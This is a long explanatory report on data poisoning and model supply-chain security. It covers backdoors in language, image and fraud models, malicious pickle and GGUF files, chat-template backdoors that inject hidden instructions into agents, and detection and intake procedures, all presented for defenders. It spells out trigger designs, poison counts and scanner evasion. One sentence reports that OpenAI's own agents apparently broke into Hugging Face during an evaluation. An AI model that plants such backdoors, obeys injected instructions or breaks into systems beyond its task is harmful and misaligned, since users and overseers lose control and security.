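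The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its answers. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

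At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents, but the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents. The 250 documents worked about equally well even though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training a partly trained model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack's success.

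It's unclear from these results whether a hospital's finished assistant would keep such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior.

Alber and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tested poisoning with false medical articles that needed no trigger. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Generating the 2,000 articles cost $5. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, standard benchmarks did not detect the damage.

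### Whether the count or the share matters

Later experiments support Souly and colleagues' view that the share of training data that is poisoned poorly predicts whether a backdoor will work. However, the number of poisoned examples needed varies a great deal.

*SilentCall* (2026) tried to train a small language model to make hidden tool calls, an attack relevant to the hospital assistant. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the attack always failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and began to succeed often at about 1,000. In contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed only 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the data, to put a reliable backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model.

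A few altered examples can also be enough to backdoor an image model. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, added a small white square to 1% of 4,708 chest X-rays (about 47 images) and changed the labels on those images. The square then triggered the backdoor 98.9% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary X-rays stayed at about 87%. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so the number needed for clinical scans could be quite different.

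A hospital therefore can't treat 250 as a safety limit. More complicated triggers can require many more poisoned samples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers made of several strings that all had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to create a backdoor even with 10,000 samples.

How much poison an attacker needs also depends on the type of model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which an attacker can make up for a smaller share of poison with a stronger trigger. If the model learns its own features (combinations of inputs that help it predict), as neural networks do, an attacker whose share is 10,000 times smaller needs a trigger only 10 times as strong. If it doesn't, the trigger has to be 100 times as strong. A bank whose fraud scorer uses another method therefore can't assume that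 the language model results apply to it.

Another reason clean data gives so little protection is that it rarely contains the trigger. The model may learn what the trigger means from the poisoned records alone, however many clean records there are. Vaccine misinformation, by contrast, has to compete with accurate articles about vaccines, so its share of the text on that subject probably does matter.

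The claims about healthcare are broader than the evidence. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that 100 to 500 samples can compromise healthcare models regardless of dataset size. Most of the experiments behind that range used general laboratory benchmarks, and the paper's attacks on hospitals are hypothetical. None of the experiments in this section used bank fraud data.

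### Two hundred payments in a million

Suppose a fraud ring gets 200 of its payments labelled legitimate in a bank's training set of 1,000,000 payments. The 200 payments follow one narrow pattern, such as late-night gift card purchases of about $200 from new accounts. Without the ring, the bank would have seen only 10 payments like this, 8 of them fraudulent.

| Invented training data | Payments | Labelled fraud | Fraud rate |
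|---|---|---|---|
| All payments, without the ring's 200 | 999,800 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| All payments, with the ring's 200 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| The pattern, without the ring's 200 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| The pattern, with the ring's 200 | 210 | 8 | 3.8% |

The ring supplied 0.02% of all the data but 95% of the data on this pattern. A model that fits the data closely will now treat such purchases as fairly safe.

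The bank's usual tests would barely show the change. If the model normally misses 80 of 1,000 known frauds, and two of the 920 it catches fit the pattern, the poisoned model might miss 82. The number missed typically varies by about nine between test sets by chance alone. But the ring can take $600,000 by making 3,000 purchases of $200 each.

The attack could still fail. If the scorer uses decision trees, it sorts payments into groups, and developers can set a minimum group size. With a minimum of 5,000, a tree can't give these 210 payments their own score, and the other payments in their group dilute the ring's effect. The same setting would also stop the model from learning to detect a new type of fraud with only 200 cases.

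The bank could also limit how many payments from each account enter training. If the ring used 10 accounts and the limit were five payments each, 50 of its payments would remain, still 83% of the pattern. The limit makes the attack harder because the ring needs more accounts, but doesn't prevent it.

### Approving sources and using hashes

Source approval means deciding which data may enter training and who may change it. The inventory already lists each dataset's source and the people who can change it. The provenance record should add every processing step and, for dispute outcomes, the old value, the new value, the time and the name of the employee who made each change. The bank can then find an employee who has altered an unusual number of outcomes. However, an approved source can still contain misleading data, since the ring is making normal use of the bank's own payment system, which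 is an approved source.

Public data also needs a check at download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for about $60. Such datasets consist largely of links, so someone who buys an expired web address can replace the image there after the curators have approved it.

Hashes can stop that attack if the curators publish one for each image and the downloader rejects any image that no longer matches. But a hash shows only that data hasn't changed since someone computed it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. If false edits are in place when the curators copy the site, the hash will match the poisoned version.

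The fraud scorer has the same weakness. A hash of the weekly training file can reveal that an employee edited it after export, but not that the employee changed a dispute outcome before then or that the ring deliberately left its payments undisputed.

### Auditing labels and looking for unusual records

In a label audit, people re-examine a sample of records and decide whether the labels are right. A random sample of 1,000 from the million payments has only an 18% chance of including any of the ring's, and the bank would need to sample about 15,000 for a 95% chance. Auditing a few payments from every narrow pattern works much better, because almost any payment drawn from the ring's pattern will belong to the ring. However, a payment that the ring made with its own money will pass if the auditor checks only the label, so the auditor also has to check whether the accounts share devices, addresses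 or recipients.

Outlier checks look for records that differ from others with the same label. Tamang tested two checks that examine a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each record. Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and ranks records by how far they lie along it. Activation clustering splits each class in two and flags the smaller group if it is suspiciously small.

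Clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, it caught none when 10% of the training images were poisoned. In that test, spectral analysis did barely better than chance, and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

Clustering probably failed because it flagged a group only if the group made up no more than 35% of its class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, and the attack moved another 5,000 into one of them, so poison made up half of that class. At a 5% poisoning rate, poison made up a third of the class, and clustering caught 96% of it. A reviewer should ask what range of poisoning rates a check can detect, since a larger attack may be harder to detect.

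Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. In *RPP* (2026), the same two methods caught 93% and 98% of the poison from BadNets, a basic attack that stamps a patch on images and changes their labels. They caught only 12% and 9% of the poison from Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. Checks can also raise false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Tamang's clustering check flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 harmless images in the other two.

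An influence check measures how much a training record contributed to a particular decision. The exact method is to remove the record, retrain the model and see how the decision changes, but practical tools only estimate this effect. If the bank already suspects a purchase, the tool may help it find the ring's earlier payments. Without a suspicious decision to start from, the bank won't know which decision to check.

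Influence checks can also underestimate the effect of poisoned records that are nearly identical. Removing one of the ring's 200 payments changes almost nothing, because the other 199 have nearly the same effect on the model. The bank will learn more by removing whole groups, such as all accounts opened in the same month, and retraining. Finding a backdoor after training, when the data may no longer be available, requires different tests that examine the model's weights.

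### Keeping trusted data and delaying feedback

A bank needs some test data that an attacker couldn't have influenced. Setting aside a random fifth of the usual records doesn't achieve this, because about a fifth of the ring's payments will end up there too, and the test will count the poisoned model's approvals of them as correct. The labels in the trusted data should come from investigations, not from the fact that customers didn't report fraud, and the bank should never train the model on this data.

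Testing on trusted data still misses any pattern the data doesn't contain. The bank can add simulated payments based on fraud its investigators expect, and compare the model's scores before and after each retraining. This catches the ring only if someone thought to simulate late-night gift card purchases, and it catches a backdoor only if the data happens to include the trigger.

Delaying the use of feedback labels gives cardholders time to report fraud. If the bank labels a payment as genuine because nobody disputed it within a week, it will mislabel a thief's payments whenever the card's owner takes longer than that to check a statement. The bank could instead wait until the dispute period ends before labeling undisputed payments as genuine. It can still add investigated fraud cases immediately to train the model on new attacks.

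That compromise leaves the newest training data with confirmed frauds but few confirmed genuine payments, so recent behavior will look more dangerous than it is unless the developers correct for the imbalance. Delay also doesn't help with payments from the ring's own accounts, because nobody will ever dispute them. The 90-day minimum account age in the earlier threat model makes the ring wait longer but won't stop it if it is patient.

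Hospitals also have a feedback problem when models learn from routine records. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits, and other models later train on the notes. The attack would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. No known attack has used this method. A label audit would find nothing wrong because the notes accurately record real conversations. Detecting the coordination would require comparing records across patients, which many hospitals avoid because of privacy rules.

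### Training shared between hospitals or banks

Federated learning lets several organizations train a model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends each member the current weights, and each member trains on its own data and returns an update, its proposed change to the weights. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result and starts another round. Because the records stay with the members, the coordinator can't inspect them for evidence of poisoning.

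Suppose one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that if all the hospitals contribute equally, the poisoned images make up 0.025% of the combined data. They make up 1.25% of that one hospital's data, so a local check is much more likely to find them, but the local staff include whoever planted them.

A malicious member can also send a false update without tampering with its training data. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 21 to one weight. The average is 5.0, largely because of the last hospital. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that one member can't control by sending an extreme value. Here, the median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, is about 1.03.

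These methods assume that most members are honest and that dishonest updates look unusual. An attacker can send 1.1 instead of 21 and push slightly in the same direction across many weights and rounds. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers evaded robust aggregation by keeping their updates within the normal range. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes another 2026 study in which the poisoned data was spread across honest members. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time with less than 10% of the training data poisoned, and defenses that looked for a malicious member missed it.

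Robust aggregation can also discard useful information. A hospital that treats many patients with rare cancers will send unusual updates, as will the first bank to encounter a new kind of fraud. The coordinator can't tell from the updates alone whether such a member is malicious or has different patients or customers.

A consortium can investigate by retraining the model without each member in turn and comparing the results on trusted data. With 50 members, this takes 50 extra training runs, so the consortium might do it before major releases instead of every week. The coordinator also needs to see individual updates to take their median or trace a bad one. Some consortia encrypt updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, which protects patients' privacy but usually rules out both. Before joining, members should agree on how to resolve this conflict and who may demand an inspection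 of another member's data.

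## Checking downloaded model files for hidden code

The supplier of the X-ray classifier starts from a model that strangers trained, usually on data the supplier can't inspect. The supplier can and should inspect the downloaded files before anyone opens them, because code hidden in them can run during loading with the same access to files and passwords as the person loading the model.

### How loading a model can start a program

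Many Python developers save models with pickle, the language's built-in serialization tool. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Most are harmless, such as making a list or adding a number to it. To rebuild other kinds of objects, pickle also has instructions that call a named function with chosen arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands. Python calls it while loading the file, and the model may work normally afterward.

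The popular PyTorch framework often stores pickle data inside a compressed archive, so a model file can contain pickle instructions even if its name doesn't include "pickle".

Even a damaged pickle file can be dangerous, because Python carries out the file's instructions in order. Suppose the tenth instruction starts the attacker's program and the eleventh is invalid. The data scientist sees an error message and assumes the download failed, but the program is already running. A supplier should therefore treat a failed load of an untrusted pickle file as a possible break-in.

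A model's repository, the folder of files its publisher keeps on a hub, can also contain Python code. Some new model designs need code that the framework lacks, so the publisher supplies it. Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, runs this code if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Hive Security lists abuse of that setting among five ways to attack users of model hubs. Other publishers tell users to run a setup script. An attacker who does the same doesn't need a software flaw, because the user starts the program.

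Language models for ordinary computers usually come as GGUF files, which contain the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. The start of the file lists where each tensor (block of weights) begins and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those parts. Suppose the last tensor ends at byte 5,000,000,000 but the file continues to byte 5,011,500,000. The software ignores the final 11.5 million bytes, which is enough to hold a complete Windows program. Loading the model doesn't start the hidden program, so the attacker needs another way to extract and run it.

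A model file's chat template can give an attacker a way to run code. The template runs every time the model replies, and is usually written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that C++ runtimes such as llama.cpp use a restricted version of Jinja2 that can't reach the operating system. A related Python package, llama-cpp-python, had a flaw in 2024 that let a template run code directly. Even in a runtime without such flaws, a template can add hidden instructions to the text the model reads. These instructions can lead to an attacker's program running if the model controls tools, or if the user runs a command copied from its reply.

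### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a file format that holds only tensors and a list of their names, shapes and positions. It has no instruction for calling a function, which removes the main danger of pickle. According to Düzgün, its loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the weights.

The model's other files can still be tampered with. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that GGUF uses a single file, while a typical safetensors repository has several separate settings files. One of these holds the chat template, which an attacker can change as easily as in a GGUF file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that when only weights are shared, users must instead trust the architecture, the custom layers,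 the code that prepares inputs and the software they depend on.

A settings file can make the X-ray classifier mislabel scans even if the file contains no code. Suppose the classifier produces two scores, and its configuration labels the first "urgent" and the second "normal". If someone swaps the labels, urgent scans will go to the bottom of the reading list. Checking the hash of the weights file won't detect the change, because the weights are the same.

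Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, hid a branch in a wrapper, the code that prepares a model's inputs and processes its answers. The branch altered the answers only if a marker in the wrapper matched values in a separate settings file, so inspecting either file alone wouldn't reveal the full condition. They tested this on 15 language and vision-language models without changing any weights.

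The attack also needs a secret key, which isn't in the published files and which someone has to supply when the system runs. A stranger who uploads the files to a hub can't easily put that key on a hospital's server, but a contractor who installs the system could. The experiment therefore supports reviewing installation work more than it supports treating every settings file as dangerous.

The safety of formats that contain no code also depends on the software that reads them. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a flaw in llama.cpp, rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity and since fixed, that let a malformed GGUF file make the program read or overwrite memory outside the allotted space. Digregorio and colleagues describe another flaw, from early 2025, that let files in the supposedly safe .keras format run code on loading even with the framework's "safe mode" on. A supplier that accepts only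 safer formats still has to keep its loading software up to date.

### Chat templates as backdoors

In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security described how an attacker could hide instructions in a GGUF template. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, the company had reported the problem in June to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a popular runtime. Neither classed it as a direct vulnerability, which left users to vet the models themselves.

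Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well the attack works. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template makes from it, and P the attacker's hidden instructions. The altered template works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger, the model reads P + T(m).
- Otherwise, the model reads T(m).

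P comes before the operator's standing instructions, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. The change takes fewer than ten lines, while a legitimate template can be hundreds of lines long.

The tests covered 18 models from seven families on four runtimes. The trigger cut the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In a separate test, it made them include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance didn't measurably change.

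The researchers also tested models that use tools, across 3,868 runs of two benchmarks. The hidden instructions redirected the tools despite every prompt injection defense the benchmarks offered. In two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, they used poisoned templates to leak credentials and insert malicious code. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the poisoned files.

For the hospital assistant, a trigger could be an ordinary phrase such as "discharge summary". A filter that checks incoming letters for suspicious instructions would miss the hidden ones, because they come from the template. Limiting the assistant's tools would still help, since a hidden instruction can't make the assistant open a payment request if it has no tool for that.

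The results don't show how likely a hospital is to install a poisoned template, because the researchers installed the files themselves. An average over 18 models is a poor guide to how any particular one behaves. The attack fails if the operator replaces the file's template with one it has reviewed.

Replacing templates is less work than it may appear. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so most publishers evidently reuse a common one. If a downloaded template exactly matches the original developer's, a reviewer can rely on an earlier review of it. If it doesn't, the reviewer can concentrate on the differences.

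### Malicious models on public hubs

Researchers have found harmful files on Hugging Face for years, though many of the early ones were probably demonstrations. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a March 2024 repost of an Ars Technica report, describes about 100 models that the security company JFrog flagged. All performed hidden actions when loaded, and Hugging Face had caught none of them. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept uploaded by researchers or curious users.

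In February 2025, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that used a technique they called nullifAI. Each contained a pickle file that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it, then failed with an error. As Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains, Hugging Face's pickle scanner reported the error but missed the dangerous functions that came before it. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months.

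The attackers had also compressed the models in an unusual way, which probably helped the files get past the scanner but prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method. JFrog's researchers were more concerned, because a demonstration doesn't usually let an outsider control someone's computer.

The evidence for a similar case in March 2026 comes from a single report. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle file. The file was online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner either found no issue or hadn't finished. A person could have rejected it based on size alone, because a language model's weights are normally hundreds of megabytes or more.

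The attack with the largest download count imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 that removes personal information from text. Hospitals and banks might well want such a tool. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on Hugging Face, as it reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loading script that installed a password stealer on Windows computers.

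A fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). HiddenLayer called these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are a poor measure of how many people ran the repository's script. The Hacker News also lists six other repositories with a similar script.

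The script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it installed without altering the repository or the script's hash. A reviewer should therefore reject a loading script that downloads commands or programs, even if its hash is correct.

### The GGUF attacks of November 2026

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

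Mir2k appended a Windows program to the weights of two models, then changed their chat templates so that every reply began with a line of code. If a user ran the line in Windows' command tool, the line extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) date the uploads to November 22 and 24. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives only November 22, but as the date the account's repositories were created, so the dates are compatible. All three report that Mir2k changed the templates on November 26. Anyone who read the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong with it, although the program was already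 in the file.

The three timdedid models were identical copies aimed at AI agents. If a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

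The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27 and, according to Faisal, 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled them. Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected, since one person can download a file several times. That limit doesn't quite hold for a company, where one download into a shared registry can reach many people. Nobody knows how many users ran the malicious commands.

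Disabling the repositories didn't remove the copies. On November 29, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another source of models. It had been downloaded 173 times and had the same hash as the malicious original.

### What the counts say about risk

According to Faisal, Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it couldn't rule out malicious behavior in the weights themselves.

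The Next Web (2026) reports a far larger figure from the security company Protect AI, which had scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. An unsafe issue isn't necessarily an attack, since a harmless pickle file can contain functions that an attacker could also use. Neither figure measures a careful supplier's chance of downloading a malicious model, which depends on where the supplier looks and whom it trusts.

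The malware in these cases mostly searched for passwords and cryptocurrency, so the attackers were probably targeting individuals. The supplier could still be badly harmed, because a password stolen from one developer's browser might open the cloud account where it keeps its training scans.

Popularity is a poor guide to a model's safety, because attackers can fake it. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in November 2026 whose accounts gave one another's projects about 340,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A supplier also can't assume that the files on a model hub are exactly what the publisher uploaded. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably broken into one such hub, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July 2026.

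### What each kind of check misses

A supplier can accept only certain file formats, scan files without running them (static scanning), or run a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software records what the model does.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only safer formats, such as safetensors | Pickle instructions and programs appended to the weights | Malicious templates, settings and scripts; flaws in the loading software |
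| Static scanning | Known attack patterns and unexplained bytes | New methods; files that the scanner can't read |
| Watched execution | Unexpected use of files, networks or other programs | Code that stays inactive during the test; changes to the model's answers |

Static scanners often check files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs notes that Checkmarx, another security company, found functions missing from the list that Hugging Face's pickle scanner used. A stricter scanner can allow only approved functions, but this causes false alarms. The tool PickleBall works out which operations a particular pickle file needs and blocks the rest. Digregorio and colleagues report that its false positive rate is above 20%.

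A file can also be too large to scan. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's documentation says its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even if each weight uses only four bits. The supplier should record such a model as "not checked" unless another scanner has read it.

Digregorio and colleagues developed MOAT, a method that monitors a model while it runs. It divides the model's use into loading, prediction and training, and defines which operating system requests the model should need to make in each phase. For example, a classifier has to read its weights while loading, but has no obvious reason to start another program. MOAT records the model's requests and raises an alarm if one falls outside the approved set, so it doesn't need to recognize the file format or the attack.

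The researchers tested MOAT on 31 proof-of-concept attacks. Of these, 23 came from eight published vulnerabilities, four from a vulnerability not yet public and four from an earlier research attack. They also ran 77,974 real models from Hugging Face, and compared MOAT with other tools on 334 models from an earlier dataset. They observed no missed attacks and no false alarms.

The large number of real models is good evidence that MOAT rarely interrupts normal work. The evidence that it catches attacks is weaker. MOAT detected all 31 attacks, but even if they were independent, it could still miss about 9% of similar attacks. Many share a vulnerability, so they amount to fewer than 31 separate tests. The researchers also plan to release their tools only after peer review, which delays independent testing.

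MOAT checks only for attacks on the computer, so it wouldn't detect a poisoned template that changes a model's answers. It would probably also miss the Mir2k attack during normal testing, because the hidden program starts only after a user copies a command. Comparing the length of the file with the end of its last tensor would reveal the extra bytes immediately.

Malware can also hide its malicious behavior when it detects that it is being tested. The password stealer in the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines and debugging tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The Mir2k program also checked for signs of a sandbox. A test run that shows nothing malicious is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the supplier should still inspect the files.

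### An intake procedure for the X-ray supplier

The supplier should bring every outside model through one route, on a machine that holds no patient scans or passwords.

1. **Verify the publisher.** KIberblick advises following the link from the developer's official website, because a search on the hub can turn up imitations. The reviewer should compare the account name letter by letter and ignore the download count. If a third party converted or compressed the model, the reviewer needs to know who did it and how. Often the supplier can avoid the question by downloading the original and converting it itself.

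2. **Pin the exact version.** The reviewer records the repository's commit, an identifier for its contents at one moment, and a hash of every file. Each later download must use that commit, not the latest version. Pinning a Mir2k model on November 25 would have kept out the altered template but not the hidden program, so the pinned files still need checking.

3. **Convert the format.** If the publisher offers safetensors, the supplier should use it. Converting a pickle file means loading it, so the supplier should do this on a disposable machine with no network connection, copy out only the new weights file and then erase the machine. Before erasing it, the reviewer can run 100 sample X-rays through the old and new versions. Matching scores show that the conversion preserved the model, though hostile code could have altered the weights before the comparison.

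4. **Read templates and settings as code.** An X-ray classifier probably has no chat template, but it has labels, image-preparation settings and perhaps custom layers. The reviewer should check that each label matches the right output and find a reason for every custom function. If the supplier later adds a language model to draft reports, it will also have a template to review.

5. **Load the model in isolation.** The supplier loads the converted model with up-to-date software on a machine without network access, and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and whether it tries to connect to anything. The test should include some predictions and a short training run, because the supplier will later adapt the model to its own X-rays and an attack may wait until then. Any unexplained activity stops the intake.

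6. **Store an internal copy.** The accepted files go into the model registry with their hashes and the reviewer's notes. Developers then load models only from the registry. The supplier can later sign the files as well. If researchers report a malicious file, the supplier can search the registry for its hash and find copies under other names.

Chat templates need particular care because the one a hub displays may differ from the one in the downloaded file. According to CISCai's *Chat Template Editor*, Hugging Face's interface returns the default template from an arbitrary GGUF file in the repository. The reviewer should extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the original developer's. The *ggufdoctor* tool, according to its PyPI page, runs both templates on a fixed set of conversations and reports any differences.

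Testing a template on a fixed set of conversations may miss the attacker's trigger, so a reviewer also has to read the template's conditional statements. There is good reason for a template to check whether a message came from the user or the system, but rarely to search the user's message for a phrase such as "What is". Once the reviewer approves a template, the operator can configure the runtime to use that copy instead of the one in the model file.

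A hospital that buys the classifier can't repeat all of these steps, but it can ask the supplier for the base model's publisher, commit and hashes, and for records of the conversion and the isolated test. A supplier that followed the procedure can send these the same day. If the supplier can't name the publisher, the hospital should assume that nobody checked the file.

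## Testing model weights for hidden backdoors

A downloaded model can pass every file check and still have a backdoor in its weights. Reading the weights won't reveal it, so the reviewer has to look for it in the model's outputs and its intermediate calculations (activations).

### What counts as a backdoor

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* defines a backdoor through a rule, V, that sorts every possible input x into triggers, where V(x) = 1, and ordinary inputs, where V(x) = 0. If C is a clean model and r is the output the attacker wants, the backdoored model M works as follows:

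- If V(x) = 0, then M(x) = C(x).
- If V(x) = 1, then M(x) = r.

Real backdoors do this imperfectly, so the definition allows two error rates, both of which must be low: the share of triggers that fail to work and the share of ordinary inputs that set off the backdoor by accident. A classifier that rates every X-ray as normal has no failed triggers, but the first radiologist to use it would reject it because it also rates abnormal X-rays as normal when no trigger is present.

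A backdoor's trigger can be as simple as a white square in the corner of an image, or it can depend on ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that are helpful during testing but turn harmful when their instructions mention a particular year. A hospital could test such a model thoroughly in December and miss the harmful behavior, which would start in January when the year in the instructions changed.

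### How attackers plant backdoors and why they survive fine-tuning

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning someone else's training data, or by training the backdoor directly into a model and then publishing that model.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), researchers used the first few of an image model's 12 processing blocks for the backdoor and moved the original blocks to later positions to make room. They designed the edited model to capture the images that a victim later used for fine-tuning, which for the X-ray supplier would be patients' scans. The edited model was somewhat less accurate than the original, partly because some of the original blocks had to be removed.

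An attacker can also change the model's architecture by adding a small module that overrides the model's answer when the input contains the trigger. Another attack tampers with the compiler, the program that prepares a model for a particular chip, in which case the published weights may contain no backdoor.

Fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the new data rarely contains the trigger, so training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. *BadPre* (2021) planted backdoors in pretrained language models and found that they still worked after users had adapted the models to new tasks. Longer fine-tuning generally weakened the backdoors but also lowered accuracy on clean text.

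Ordinary safety training doesn't dependably remove backdoors, but specialized training can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while training it to behave well, improved backdoor removal even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

### How detectors work

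For each label a classifier can give, trigger reconstruction searches for a small change that pushes many different images to that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a backdoor trigger. This is practical for a classifier with ten labels, but a language model can produce far too many answers to run this search for each one.

Activation analysis looks for unusual behavior inside a model, for example by stimulating individual neurons to see whether one can take over the output, or by comparing activations on different inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but disabling those features didn't necessarily prevent the language change.

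A third method trains a classifier on models instead of images. Researchers build hundreds of small models, put backdoors in half of them, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier may work poorly on a backdoor unlike any in its training set.

Pruning removes neurons that look suspicious, such as those that react strongly to small changes in the input, without first determining whether the model has a backdoor. But the model may need those neurons for its intended task.

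### A backdoor that wakes after adaptation

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on people who adapt a downloaded image model through visual prompt learning. In this method, the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every image, which steers the model toward a new task. The backdoor needs both the border and a trigger.

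The attacker doesn't know what border the victim will learn, so the attack rehearses the victim's work:

1. The attacker learns a border using data similar to the victim's.
2. With the border fixed, the attacker trains the model to give the wrong answer when the trigger is present and the right answer otherwise.
3. The attacker repeats both steps, then publishes the model without the border.

The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on an image of 224 by 224. On adapted versions of one common model, ResNet50, it produced the attacker's chosen label 98.7% of the time for everyday photographs, 99.2% for house numbers and 96.9% for satellite images. In a second version of the attack, which aimed only to cause a wrong answer, the three models tested misclassified between 92% and 98% of triggered images. Before adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's label 0.10% of the time, the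 same rate as in a clean model.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defenses on models adapted to everyday photographs.

| Defense | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger reconstruction | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Neuron stimulation, then trigger reconstruction | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | 50 classifiers trained on models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged the two BiT models; 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNet models |
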